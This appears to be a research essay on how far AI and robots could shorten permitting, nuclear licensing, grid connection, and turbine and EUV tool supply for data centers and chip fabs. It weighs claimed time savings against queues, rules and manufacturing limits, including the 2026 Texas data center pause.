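VerWey argues that permitting rules are part of why the United States builds fabs slowly. His construction times don't measure how much these rules matter, because he starts counting after the builder has the permits needed to begin. By this measure, American fabs of the 2010s took 276 days longer than Taiwanese ones. Regulation could explain some of that gap only if officials also delayed work later, for example over permits for the chemicals a fab uses.

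In Exyte's schedules, 8 months of the 19-month gap between the two countries fall before construction. Permits could therefore explain roughly 42% of the gap at most, or about a fifth if half of those 8 months were spent on design. Taiwan's round-the-clock work and greater experience probably explain more of the gap than permits do.

The history of American fabs also suggests that permits alone don't explain slow construction. The main federal air and water laws were already in force in the 1990s, when builders finished American fabs about eight months faster than in the 2010s. Regulators may have applied the laws more strictly over time, but fabs also became more complicated. In VerWey's figures, fabs take even longer to build in Southeast Asia (781 days) than in the Americas, although Singapore offers chipmakers plots with roads and power already in place.

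Permits can matter more when a chipmaker changes an existing fab. Intel's flexible air permit for its plant in Aloha, Oregon, allowed any change that kept emissions under an agreed limit. The company then made 150 to 200 changes without separate approvals, which saved "hundreds of business days", according to a source VerWey cites. An AI that wrote applications faster would have saved less time than the flexible permit, which made most of the applications unnecessary.

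### AI in environmental reviews

PermitAI is a set of tools that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has been developing since 2023 to speed up NEPA reviews. One tool searches more than 140,000 past documents, another sorts public comments by topic, and a third drafts sections of new reviews. About 750 people have tested the tools, according to the laboratory's slides, *PermitAI*.

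The laboratory reports that AI cuts the time spent sorting comments by 94%, based on more than ten real cases at four federal agencies. It estimates a gain of around 50% in research, based on feedback from testers. The saving in drafting is much smaller, at one to five hours per subsection, or up to roughly 15% of drafting time.

The drafting figure comes from a test that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built with OpenAI. The laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) explains that 19 experts made 102 tasks from published impact statements. The AI had to find facts in several reference documents and write a section from them. The test leaves out fieldwork, because the original reviewers had already collected the facts. The laboratory says the AI still needs human oversight.

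These percentages apply to individual tasks, so the saving on a whole review would be smaller. Suppose a review takes 24 months, including 8 months of drafting and 2 of sorting comments, both on the critical path. Cutting drafting by 15% and sorting by 94% would save about three months, or 13%. The laboratory hasn't reported how much sooner any review finished.

A mistake could also add more time than the tools save. If the software files an important objection under the wrong heading and the agency never answers it, opponents have a better case in court. In *AI is entering federal permitting*, the Northern Alaska Environmental Center, a campaign group, welcomes easier searches of old reviews but worries about public oversight of the tools.

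### Reactor licenses

A company that wants to build a reactor can apply to the NRC for a construction permit and later for an operating license. The reactor developer TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build a plant in Kemmerer, Wyoming, and received its construction permit in March 2026. The technical review took less than 18 months, nine months faster than the NRC had expected, according to Power Magazine's *A Historic First*. Another project in Clinch River, Tennessee, got its permit after a 14-month review, according to the NRC (2026).

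AI companies and government laboratories have mostly tested AI on preparing applications. The Department of Energy (2026) reports that software from the startup Everstar turned an existing safety document into 208 pages of an NRC application in one day, a job that normally takes a team four to six weeks. The result was one chapter, and the expert who checked it compared it to a first draft, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026).

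TerraPower's application had 14,000 pages, about 67 times as many. If AI wrote every chapter as quickly, it could save much labor, but the chapters would still depend on engineering analysis and tests. Teams can also write chapters at the same time, so the whole application would be finished sooner by less than the sum of the time saved on each chapter.

Idaho National Laboratory (2025) announced it would work with Microsoft on software for permit and license applications, and the two have since shown that the software can draft engineering and safety reports. Microsoft says its permitting software helped the reactor company Aalo Atomics reduce "the time-intensive permitting process by 92%". That figure is hard to check because Microsoft doesn't say which steps it counted or how long they took before.

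The NRC uses AI too. Its staff have a tool called SimplifAI for reviewing requests to raise the power of existing reactors. Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* says the tool supports their judgment but doesn't replace it. Staff also use Microsoft's Copilot to look up precedents and compare documents (NRC, *Licensing Efficiencies*). The agency's chief data officer says AI is taking months off reviews (Graham, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, 2026).

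AI may well have helped shorten NRC reviews, but the agency made other changes at the same time. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) credits parallel reviews and better management with cutting up to eight months from construction-permit schedules. A presidential order also gives the agency 18 months to reach final decisions, according to Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025). Mondaq's *TerraPower Successfully Navigates The NRC Permitting Process* (2026) doesn't mention AI. It attributes the quick review at Kemmerer to years of meetings before the application, a complete set of documents, and a design that separates the reactor from the generating equipment.

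AI may still be able to save a lot of time in nuclear licensing. For *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Dave (2026) examined more than 1,200 documents on advanced reactors and found that 95% of the exchanges between the NRC and applicants raised no issue that would block approval. He proposes that AI agents handle these exchanges, and estimates that an application could take 15 months and cost $28 million, compared with seven years and $500 million for an earlier reactor design by NuScale.

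Dave also claims a 65% cut in review time, which would reduce seven years to 29 months, not 15, so he may be using different baselines. The NRC's 14-month review of Clinch River suggests that NuScale's seven years is an outdated comparison, although NuScale sought a different kind of approval. The other 5% of exchanges matter most for safety, and an AI system would have to recognize them reliably.

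Even an instant construction permit would leave most of the wait for a nuclear plant. TerraPower expects to finish construction in February 2031, almost seven years after it applied. Removing the two-year wait for a permit would cut that to about five years, or by about 30%. The actual saving would be smaller, because TerraPower started building the non-nuclear parts of the plant before it had the permit. After construction, the NRC must still check that the plant is safe and issue the operating license.

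Changing the rules can remove work that AI would only speed up. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports that applicants can now reuse test data from reactor projects run by the Departments of Energy and Defense. Critics fear this could weaken independent safety checks, though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says its standards haven't changed. The agency is also losing experienced staff. One of its commissioners told Congress that interns and fellows would replace its most senior people, who are best able to notice when an AI has missed something.

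### Connecting to the grid

*Interconnection* is the process of studying, approving and physically connecting a power plant or large consumer to the grid. The grid operator runs simulations to check whether its lines and power plants can serve a new data center even if a major line or generator fails. If they can't, somebody has to build more equipment first.

Studying projects one at a time is slow because they affect each other. If two data centers apply for the last spare capacity on a line, the result for the second depends on whether the first gets built. When one withdraws, the grid operator may have to run the study again. AI could repeat the simulations quickly, but the operator would still have to guess which developers will go ahead with their projects, and any new power lines they need would still have to be built.

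Texas regulators approved a new process for studying loads of 75 MW or more in batches. Under proposed rules, a developer who withdraws would get back only 20% of the remaining deposit, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). A rule like this could shorten the queue more than faster simulations would, because fewer developers would reserve capacity they might never use.

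Developers can avoid some of the wait for a grid connection by generating power on site, as they did in Memphis and Abilene, but they then need air permits and a gas supply.

Another way is to use less power when the grid is under strain. Duke University's *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris et al., 2025) estimates that existing American power systems could supply 76 GW of new demand if the new users cut their consumption by 0.25% over the year, equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours. Data centers could often make partial cuts instead, use batteries, or move computing work to another site.

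For a gigawatt data center, 0.25% of a year's rent is $25–33 million, far less than the rent lost in one month of delay. Flexibility therefore looks inexpensive, even if batteries and control systems add to the cost. AI might help directly, since software could decide which computing jobs to delay.

The 76 GW estimate covers spare generating capacity but not the limits of transmission lines, so a flexible data center might still have to wait for a new line or substation. The grid operator must also agree to connect it sooner in return for a promise to cut its power use, which is a policy decision.

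### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new data center connections until regulators had audited every project waiting to join the grid. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, had connection requests totaling 474 GW, more than five times the state's record demand, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). About 90% came from data centers. ERCOT also postponed its first batch study.

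Many of these projects will probably never be built. According to National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit*, the audit could help serious developers by clearing out the others, but the order set no end date and no standard for passing. AI could answer the audit's more than 250 questions in an afternoon, but the developer still wouldn't know whether the answers were good enough to pass.

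Data centers that ran entirely on their own power at first seemed likely to escape the pause. On 21 September, however, Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centers (National Law Review, *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting*, 2026). Gas generators need air permits, so this made it harder to avoid the grid pause by generating power on site.

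Texas's environmental regulator had an automated system for electronic filings. In October, campaigners noticed that some construction permits for data centers were still being approved. The regulator suspended the permits, shut down the whole system, and required paper applications for its staff to review, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Officials gave up the faster system because the governor wanted fewer approvals.

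Abbott lost reelection on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until lawmakers passed stricter rules. Later that month, the environmental regulator resumed its reviews after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had collected the information it needed. The regulator has since approved an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data center, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

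ERCOT had not finished the grid audit by 3 December. It planned to complete the audit by 10 December and present it to regulators a week later, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Under Abbott's order, the grid pause would therefore last at least four months. Hinojosa takes office in January and could extend the pause.

A four-month wait would cost a finished gigawatt data center with no other source of power about $3.3–4.3 billion in lost rent. A data center still a year from completion might lose nothing. But the pause shows that faster construction can provoke new restrictions, since opposition in Texas grew with the number of projects. If robots let developers start ten times as many data centers, more towns would have to decide whether to accept one.

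### Special economic zones

Governments might waive such rules if they feared falling behind a rival. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes this happening in 2028. In it, the United States and China both have AI systems far more capable than people. Each government fears that waiting would give the other a military and economic lead, so each creates special economic zones where robots and factories can multiply without the usual bureaucracy.

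A *special economic zone* is an area where a government applies different rules than in the rest of the country, usually to attract industry. China opened its first ones in 1980. Singapore's industrial estates for chipmakers offer some of the same advantages, with land, power and roads prepared in advance. VerWey counts 14 semiconductor companies with 18,600 workers there. Taiwan has free trade zones, and its investment authority helped the American chipmaker Micron acquire land and get through administrative procedures faster.

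U.S. federal officials have recently sped up reactor reviews and loosened environmental rules, partly to supply power for AI. If one government refuses a project, another may offer a site, much as Mississippi let xAI run turbines on trailers just across the border from Memphis. A few willing places could host a lot of industry if they had enough land, power and water.

Texas is evidence that competition for investment is not enough to keep a state open to data centers. Governor Abbott welcomed them before he paused them, and voters then chose a candidate who wanted a stricter pause. Democrats and Republicans opposed local projects. A national government could override some state rules, especially on federal land, but it would still face lawsuits and elections. A zone might also need new power lines across land outside it.

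Texas voters weren't choosing between data centers and military defeat, however, so their choice is weaker evidence of what a country would do in an emergency. *AI 2027* assumes leaders see the rival's robots as a threat and act within months. Governments have suspended ordinary rules in wartime, but leaders may not recognize an industrial race as an emergency until one side is well ahead.

A zone also removes only the time spent getting permission. In *AI 2027*, companies in the zones still have to buy equipment, convert car factories, and transport the machines.

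## Turbines, lithography tools and other slow equipment

A company in a special economic zone could start building the day it chose a site, but it would still need machines that only a few manufacturers can make. *Long-lead equipment* is anything buyers must order at least a year ahead, such as gas turbines, large transformers and the lithography tools that print chips.

Finishing a building early is little use if this equipment is late. If crews can put up a data center's shell in 12 months but the turbines to power it take 36, the shell sits idle for 24 months. Robots that finish the shell in six months would only extend the wait to 30. The developer can postpone buying the chips, the biggest expense. But if a gigawatt of data center capacity costs $50 billion, with 65% spent on chips and 7% on power equipment, the building and everything else in it cost about $14 billion, which earns nothing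 until the turbines arrive.

### Queues and manufacturing times

Much of a three-year wait for a turbine may be time in a queue, while the manufacturer fills earlier orders. Suppose a factory takes 12 months to make a turbine, finishes 20 a year and has 60 on order. A new customer gets its turbine after about three years, but work on it doesn't start until the third year.

When the queue is long, faster manufacturing helps customers only if it lets the factory finish more machines each year. If AI cut the manufacturing time to six months but the factory still finished only 20 turbines a year, the customer would wait the same three years. Doubling output to 40 a year would cut the wait to 18 months, even if each turbine still took 12 months to make.

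Customers can also pay more to get turbines sooner, but this delays other buyers because it doesn't add any turbines. Dylan Patel says that people who foresaw the power shortage bought up turbine capacity between 2023 and 2025 and can now resell it at a high price.

### Gas turbines

GE Vernova, one of the three largest gas turbine makers, had 116 GW of turbines under contract at the end of June 2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). Of this, 53 GW were firm orders and 63 GW were slot reservations, which hold a place in the production schedule but may not become orders. The company planned to reach an annual production rate of 20 GW in the third quarter of 2026, then to produce 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030.

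Dividing the backlog by the output roughly gives the wait. The table assumes that GE Vernova takes no new orders. The second row also assumes output of 22 GW in 2027 and 27 GW in 2029, halfway between the published targets.

| Annual output | Last of the 53 GW of firm orders | Last of the 116 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20 GW | Early 2029 | Spring 2032 |
| Grows as planned | Late 2028 | Early 2031 |
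| Stays at the second-quarter rate (3 GW, or 12 GW a year) | Late 2030 | Early 2036 |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, because shipments vary from quarter to quarter, but it shows how much depends on GE Vernova meeting its targets. A new customer might also wait less than the last column suggests. Some reservations may fall through, and a utility that wants its turbine in 2032 doesn't take a 2029 slot from another customer.

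Even if output jumped, clearing a queue this long would take years. If AI helped GE Vernova reach its 2030 target of 30 GW a year immediately, the company would deliver the last of the 116 GW in spring 2030, only about nine months earlier than planned.

GE Vernova's queue of orders and reservations has roughly doubled in a year. The company reported 62 GW for the third quarter of 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025) and had 83 GW by the end of that year. By the end of September 2026 the total was 122 GW, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026). It rose by only 6 GW in that quarter, after rising by at least 16 GW in each of the previous three. But the company's chief executive expects at least 130 GW by the end of 2026, as quoted in Teleborsa's *GE Vernova rivede al rialzo guidance 2026 dopo solito terzo trimestre* (2026).

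Siemens Energy, the German manufacturer, is in a similar position. In June it described itself as "booked out" until its 2028 financial year and said that slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). Its financial year starts in October, so a customer who ordered in June 2026 and got a 2029 slot would wait 2.25 to 3.25 years.

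Siemens Energy's more recent results don't suggest that the wait for gas turbines is shrinking. The company took in about €68 billion of orders in the year to September, against sales of €44.2 billion (Käckenhoff and Steitz, 2026, *Siemens Energy beglückt Anleger mit mehr Dividende und Aktienrückkauf*). Its order book reached €164 billion, nearly four years of sales (dpa, 2026, *4,1 Milliarden*). That total also covers wind turbines and grid equipment, so it doesn't translate directly into a wait for gas turbines.

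Data centers compete with other buyers for gas turbines. S&P Global reports that Siemens Energy expects the world to add 110–120 GW of gas turbines a year, of which 70–80 GW is a "base market" driven by trends such as countries replacing coal with gas. AI companies may be able to outbid some of these buyers, since Siemens Energy's customers already pay extra for early delivery and care more about speed than efficiency.

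### Transformers

A *transformer* raises or lowers the voltage of electricity. Power travels long distances at high voltage, so a large data center on the grid needs transformers to bring the voltage down to a level its equipment can use. Generating power on site with turbines doesn't always remove this need, because a large on-site plant usually needs transformers too.

Waiting times for transformers are harder to establish than those for turbines, because GE Vernova and Siemens Energy report transformers together with other grid equipment and give the totals in money. GE Vernova's orders for this equipment rose by 66% in the second quarter of 2026, Turbomachinery Magazine reports. Data center customers had ordered more than $5 billion of it by the middle of the year, over twice as much as in all of 2025. These figures show strong demand, but the rise could reflect higher prices as well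 as more equipment. The 29% of American contractors who blamed electrical equipment for delays are some evidence that it is arriving late.

GE Vernova has agreed to pay $9 billion for Trench Group, a maker of high-voltage grid equipment with 11 factories, according to Teleborsa. The purchase should close at the end of 2027. It would give GE Vernova more control over its parts, but it wouldn't add production capacity unless GE Vernova expanded the factories.

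A new design, the *solid-state transformer*, might help more. It uses electronic switches to do much of the work of a traditional transformer. GE Vernova is developing one and expects the first orders as early as 2027, but the early units are still prototypes, so a developer in a hurry would be taking a risk on them. Developers could also buy from China, which Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean describe as the dominant maker of high-voltage transformers, if trade rules allow it.

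### Inside an EUV tool

The machines that print advanced chips are much more complex than turbines and transformers. An *EUV tool* uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest layers of a chip's circuits, and ASML is the only company that makes these tools at commercial scale. Dylan Patel expects ASML to be the main limit on AI computing power by 2028 or 2029.

He divides the machine into four main parts. The light source comes from Cymer, a company in San Diego that ASML owns. The source drops tiny beads of tin and hits each one three times with a laser. The first two hits spread the bead into the right shape, and the third makes it give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers.

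The optics, mostly from the German company Carl Zeiss, consist of about 18 curved mirrors per tool, each coated with many extremely thin layers. A flaw in one layer or a slight error in the curve can spoil the image. The *reticle stage*, made in Connecticut, holds the *mask*, a kind of stencil for one layer of the circuit. The *wafer stage* holds the silicon wafer. The two stages move in opposite directions while the light scans a patch of 26 by 33 millimeters, then move on to the next patch. Patel puts their acceleration at around nine times gravity.

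Each of these parts has its own suppliers, and Patel says the whole chain includes more than 10,000 companies. A firm that wanted to double the number of EUV tools would have to find every supplier that couldn't double its output and help it expand.

### How many tools a gigawatt needs

In March 2026, Dylan Patel estimated how many EUV tools it takes to supply a gigawatt of AI hardware a year, using Nvidia's Rubin chips as his example. A gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometer process, 6,000 from its older 5-nanometer process, and 170,000 wafers of memory.

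Each 3-nanometer wafer goes through an EUV tool about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million, or about five passes for each of them. Patel assumes that a tool handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. In a year it therefore makes

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 591,000 passes

and a gigawatt a year needs 2,000,000/591,000, or about 3.4 tools. Patel rounds this to 3.5.

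Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV tools, by his count. He expected ASML to make about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to around 100 in 2030, which would bring the total to about 700. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, that many tools could make chips for 200 GW of new data centers a year. Sam Altman's target of a gigawatt a week would use about a quarter of that capacity.

The 200 GW is an upper limit under Patel's assumptions, because phones, laptops and other products also need EUV tools. It also includes the tools that ASML ships during 2030 as if they ran all year. Without that year's shipments, the total would be about 600 tools and 170 GW.

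ASML plans to expand faster than Patel forecast. The company shipped 44 standard EUV tools in 2025 and plans about 65 for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). It intends to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and may add another 30% in 2028, which implies about 85 tools in 2027 and 110 in 2028. ASML would then pass 100 tools a year two years earlier than Patel expected. If output stayed at 110 after that, chipmakers would have about 755 tools by the end of 2030, 8% more than Patel estimated.

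Tool speed makes a much bigger difference. Tom's Hardware reports that the current model processes 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure. The next model, due in early 2027, is rated at 260. The results below keep everything else in Patel's calculation unchanged.

| Wafers per hour | Tools needed per gigawatt a year | Gigawatts a year from 700 tools |
|---|---|---|
| 75 (Patel) | 3.4 | 207 |
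| 150 (an invented middle case) | 1.7 | 414 |
| 230 (ASML's current model) | 1.1 | 635 |

ASML's rating is probably too high for the whole fleet. Older tools are slower, some layers may need longer exposures than those used for the rating, and a tool in a working fab sometimes waits for wafers. But 75 an hour looks low for 2030, when most of the tools will be recent models. Patel says he left out speed improvements to keep the sum simple, so his 200 GW is better read as a cautious estimate than as a ceiling.

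A shortage of clean rooms to put the tools in may limit chip production before a shortage of tools does. Dylan Patel thinks clean rooms are the biggest shortage in 2026 and 2027. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built hardly any new fabs for several years, so they won't have much new space until late 2027 or 2028. One of them, Micron, bought an existing fab in Taiwan from a maker of older chips, much as xAI took over an empty appliance factory.

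### A limit on faster fab upgrades

Epoch AI estimates that upgrading an existing fab takes 24 months, including 12 to 18 months of waiting for new machines. If AI made installation, testing and the yield ramp instantaneous, the upgrade would still take 12 to 18 months. It would therefore go at most about 1.3 times as fast if the machines took 18 months to arrive, and at most twice as fast if they took 12.

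Shortening the wait for machines would help about as much. If the wait fell by half and nothing else changed, the upgrade would take 15 to 18 months, which is 1.3 to 1.6 times faster than today. If AI also made everything else instantaneous, the upgrade would take 6 to 9 months, which is 2.7 to 4 times faster.

A brand-new fab has more room for improvement. It takes four to five years, and the chipmaker can order tools during construction, so waiting for them needn't lengthen the schedule. If everything except tool delivery were instantaneous, the fab would take 12 to 18 months, which is 2.7 to 5 times as fast as now. Tool delivery, which may not delay the fab at all today, would then determine the whole schedule.

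These limits assume that tools keep arriving in 12 to 18 months. ASML expects demand to exceed its output in 2027 and 2028, and Tom's Hardware reports that customers are already placing orders for 2028 and asking about 2029 and 2030. A chipmaker that ordered in October 2026 for delivery in 2028 would wait 15 to 26 months. At the upper end, the wait for tools alone would be longer than Epoch AI's entire upgrade. If AI helped hundreds of fabs prepare for new tools at once, ASML's queue would grow longer.

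More output would still help. If ASML made twice as many tools a year, chipmakers could upgrade twice as many fabs, even if each upgrade took as long as before.

### Paying suppliers to expand

Dwarkesh Patel and Dean think people underestimate how much more spending could expand the supply of such equipment. Power generation is only about 7% of a data center's cost. Doubling that cost would add about 7% to the total, which a developer might accept to avoid leaving its chips idle.

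By one estimate, the three largest turbine makers would earn about $100 billion over five years from roughly 100 GW of turbines, and invest a combined total of about $5 billion a year across all their businesses. If AI companies offered $200 billion for the same turbines, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of that investment.

The case is even stronger for chip factories. TSMC invested about $150 billion over five years, an average of $30 billion a year. Nvidia used about a fifth of TSMC's capacity, so its share was $6 billion a year. Patel and Dean compare this with the roughly $200 billion of revenue they expected Nvidia to earn in 2025. EUV tools are also cheap compared with the data centers they supply. Dylan Patel puts the cost of 3.5 tools at $1.2 billion, and the cost of the gigawatt of data center they supply each year at $50 billion. Doubling the price of the tools would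 add about 2.4% to the cost of the first gigawatt, and they would keep supplying others for years.

Dwarkesh Patel and Dean argue that suppliers haven't expanded faster because a turbine factory has to earn back its cost over decades, so at normal profit margins it makes sense only if AI demand lasts 10 to 30 years. Turbine makers also fear repeating the early 2000s, when they expanded for a boom in electricity demand that didn't come and the excess capacity almost bankrupted some of them. AI companies could remove this fear by paying enough to cover the cost of a new factory within a couple of years.

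Events since then partly support them. Their estimate of 100 GW over five years covered three manufacturers, but GE Vernova alone now plans more than that for 2026 to 2030. It has expanded mostly by re-equipping its existing plants, where it had installed about 325 new machines by mid-2026 and expected to have 400 by the end of the year. ASML raised its plans well above Dylan Patel's forecast within seven months.

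But turbine makers are giving part of their high profits to shareholders instead of spending it on new factories. GE Vernova returned $5.7 billion to its shareholders in the first nine months of 2026 and doubled its share buyback program to $20 billion, according to Zonebourse. Siemens Energy is more than tripling its dividend and plans to buy back up to €9 billion of shares by 2030, Käckenhoff and Steitz report. Both companies could afford to build more than they are building, so paying them higher prices may only make their shareholders richer. A contract that ties the extra money to new capacity would probably work better.

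Information about demand also gets lost on the way to the suppliers. Dylan Patel says that chip designers plan for a little less hardware than AI companies want, and suppliers further down the chain plan for perhaps half. He suggests that somebody could pay ASML $1 billion for the right to buy ten tools in two years, which would at least show that the demand was serious, but he doubts that ASML would agree.

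Patel's main objection is that money can't quickly produce the people who make EUV tools. He thinks Zeiss probably has fewer than 1,000 people working on the optics, all highly specialized, and that nobody can train replacements quickly. By a rough calculation, at 18 mirrors per tool, ASML's 65 tools in 2026 need about 1,170 mirrors, little more than one for each of those people. Making 110 tools would take nearly 2,000 mirrors.

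ASML evidently believes that Zeiss and the other suppliers can manage this by 2028, so the shortage of specialists doesn't rule out growth of 30% a year, but it may well prevent the more than fourfold annual growth that wartime America achieved in synthetic rubber.

### Replacing the scarce machine

Builders can also use alternatives to large gas turbines. Dylan Patel thinks there are so many that electricity won't be the main limit on AI. Developers can buy *aeroderivative* turbines, which are based on aircraft engines, or piston engines like those in trucks and ships. They can also use fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, or solar panels with batteries. Patel's firm tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-fired equipment alone, and he expects each of these technologies to supply tens of gigawatts.

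Many of the alternatives waste more fuel, but fuel is a small part of the cost of AI. Patel estimates that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an H100 chip from $1.40 to about $1.50 an hour. A developer who rented out the chip for $2.40 an hour would take in about $1,750 by starting a month sooner, enough to cover the extra cost of power for about two years.

Substitutes can develop queues too. In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova's customers ordered 61 aeroderivative turbines and 52 large ones, and the company has to make both. Small generators are also noisier and dirtier per unit of power, which may bring opposition and slower permits. According to dpa, the chief executive of Siemens Energy, which sells the large machines, told reporters that some of the new installations made him wonder whether generating power that way was sensible.

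Replacing EUV tools is harder. Chipmakers can use older *DUV* (deep ultraviolet) tools, which ASML makes in larger numbers. China makes 7-nanometer chips this way. Dwarkesh Patel suggested the idea to Dylan Patel, noting that Nvidia's 7-nanometer A100 does about 312 trillion calculations a second, while the newer B100 does just over 1,000 trillion of the same kind. If chips made with an older process are only a third as fast, and better design could make up some of the difference, old fabs might supply another 50 to 100 GW of chips.

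Dylan Patel replied that the loss would be much larger, because big AI models run on many chips at once. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighboring chips, and roughly a tenth of that between racks. Older processes put less computing power on each chip, so a model has to be spread over more chips and its data crosses the slow links more often. He says Nvidia's Blackwell chips run some models about 20 times as fast as its older Hopper chips, though their raw speed is only two or three times as high.

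That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Patel himself says, Hopper and Blackwell come from the same generation of manufacturing process. The twentyfold gain must therefore have come from design, networking and software. Chip designers could apply some of these improvements to a 7-nanometer chip, though Patel says not all of them. The loss from going back to an old process could be anywhere from threefold to well over tenfold. Older chips also need more electricity for the same work, so using them would reduce demand for ASML's tools but increase demand for turbines.

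Memory involves a similar trade-off. AI chips use *high-bandwidth memory*, which stacks memory chips and connects them with thousands of wires. Ordinary memory stores three to four times as much data per wafer. But a high-bandwidth stack delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second, 20 to 40 times more than the 64 to 128 gigabytes a second that ordinary memory delivers in the same space. An AI chip with ordinary memory would spend most of its time waiting for data.

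Companies can get more work out of existing chips by accepting slower answers. Patel thinks Anthropic could cut the price of Opus 4.6 by a factor of four or five if the model ran at half the speed, because each chip could serve more requests at once. He says there is no demand for this, since customers with valuable work want it done quickly. That might change if chips became scarce enough, especially for jobs that can run overnight. Chipmakers could also double the power through each chip, which Patel thinks might give 20% more performance with better cooling.

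### What AI and robots could do in toolmaking

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether AI or robots can speed up the manufacture of EUV tools or large turbines. For now, the best anyone can do is identify which parts of the work resemble things AI already does.

AI could help most easily with planning. ASML has to coordinate thousands of suppliers, and one late part can hold up a machine worth hundreds of millions of dollars. AI could watch for shortages, redesign a part so that a second supplier can make it, and write the control programs for new machine tools. If GE Vernova got each of its 400 new machines working properly a few weeks sooner, it would produce more turbines in the first year, but the queue would not be shorter in the long run unless the machines also produced more.

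AI could also help with measurement. Zeiss has to check every mirror for minute errors, and a system that found the cause of each error sooner might save some mirrors from rework. If one mirror in five needed a second coating (an invented figure), avoiding all those repeats would free one coating run in six, though each run would take as long as before.

AI might help most with the shortage of specialists, though this is also the most speculative possibility. AI could advise new employees as they work, as Forethought imagines for factories in general, and let experienced staff supervise more people. How well this works depends on how much of the specialists' skill anyone has recorded. A worker who has learned over twenty years to recognize a bad coating may be unable to explain how, and only about 1,200 mirrors a year gives an AI few examples to learn from.

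Low volumes are also a problem for robots. Pile-driving robots repeat one operation thousands of times, while ASML builds about 65 machines a year, each with a huge number of different parts, and changes the design every few years. Turbine factories are a better prospect, because every turbine contains many similar blades. Blades may be a good place to start, since Elon Musk told Dwarkesh Patel that the wait for a particular blade in one turbine he looked at ran past 2030. Robots could load the machines, grind the castings and inspect them around the clock. They would help less if the shortage was in casting furnaces, because somebody would have to build more of those first.

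ASML could also increase the output of tools chipmakers already own, which would avoid most of these problems. It sells upgrades that let installed tools process more wafers, and Tom's Hardware notes that these add capacity much sooner than new tools or fabs. Strong demand for upgrades helped push ASML's service revenue about €400 million above its forecast in the third quarter of 2026. If AI found software changes that made 700 tools 10% faster, chipmakers would gain as much capacity as from 70 new tools, more than ASML expects to make in 2026.

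Chip designers could reduce the number of EUV passes each gigawatt needs. Memory makers hope to stack memory cells in three dimensions by around the end of the decade, which would store far more data per pass. In Dylan Patel's example, everything other than the 3-nanometer wafers accounts for 0.9 million of the 2 million passes, so even memory that needed no EUV would cut the number of tools per gigawatt by at most 45%. AI could speed up design and simulation, but memory makers would still have to refit their fabs with different machines, which they would also have to wait for.

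## How fast robots could be made, by people and then by robots

Robots won't speed up much construction until there are millions of them, and people will have to make most of the first few million. In their April 2026 study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière ask how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers stay in charge, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots.

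### Production run by people

Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Annual production had been doubling every six months since 2022, and at that rate would reach around 75 million in 2031. They don't rely on this trend, because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Also, most of today's buyers want humanoids for research or publicity, because the robots can't do much useful work yet.

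Production of most other robots is growing more slowly:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of annual production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Denain and Rivière consider the trend for four-legged robots more reliable than the one for humanoids, because companies already buy the four-legged ones for inspection and security work.

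If demand for humanoids jumped, output couldn't rise far above its current trend until new factories opened. That would take 6 to 9 months at best in China, and more than two years in most Western countries unless companies converted existing plants. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière think about 40,000 people could build these plants, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

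The floor space estimate assumes that Agility Robotics will make far more robots than it does now. The company makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year in a 70,000-square-foot plant, and hopes to make 10,000. Denain and Rivière assume it will make about 6,000, or 0.09 per square foot, close to a car plant's 0.1 cars per square foot. If the plant never made more than 500 a year, making 10 million humanoids a year would take 1.4 billion square feet, almost 13 times the estimate.

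### The shortage of gears

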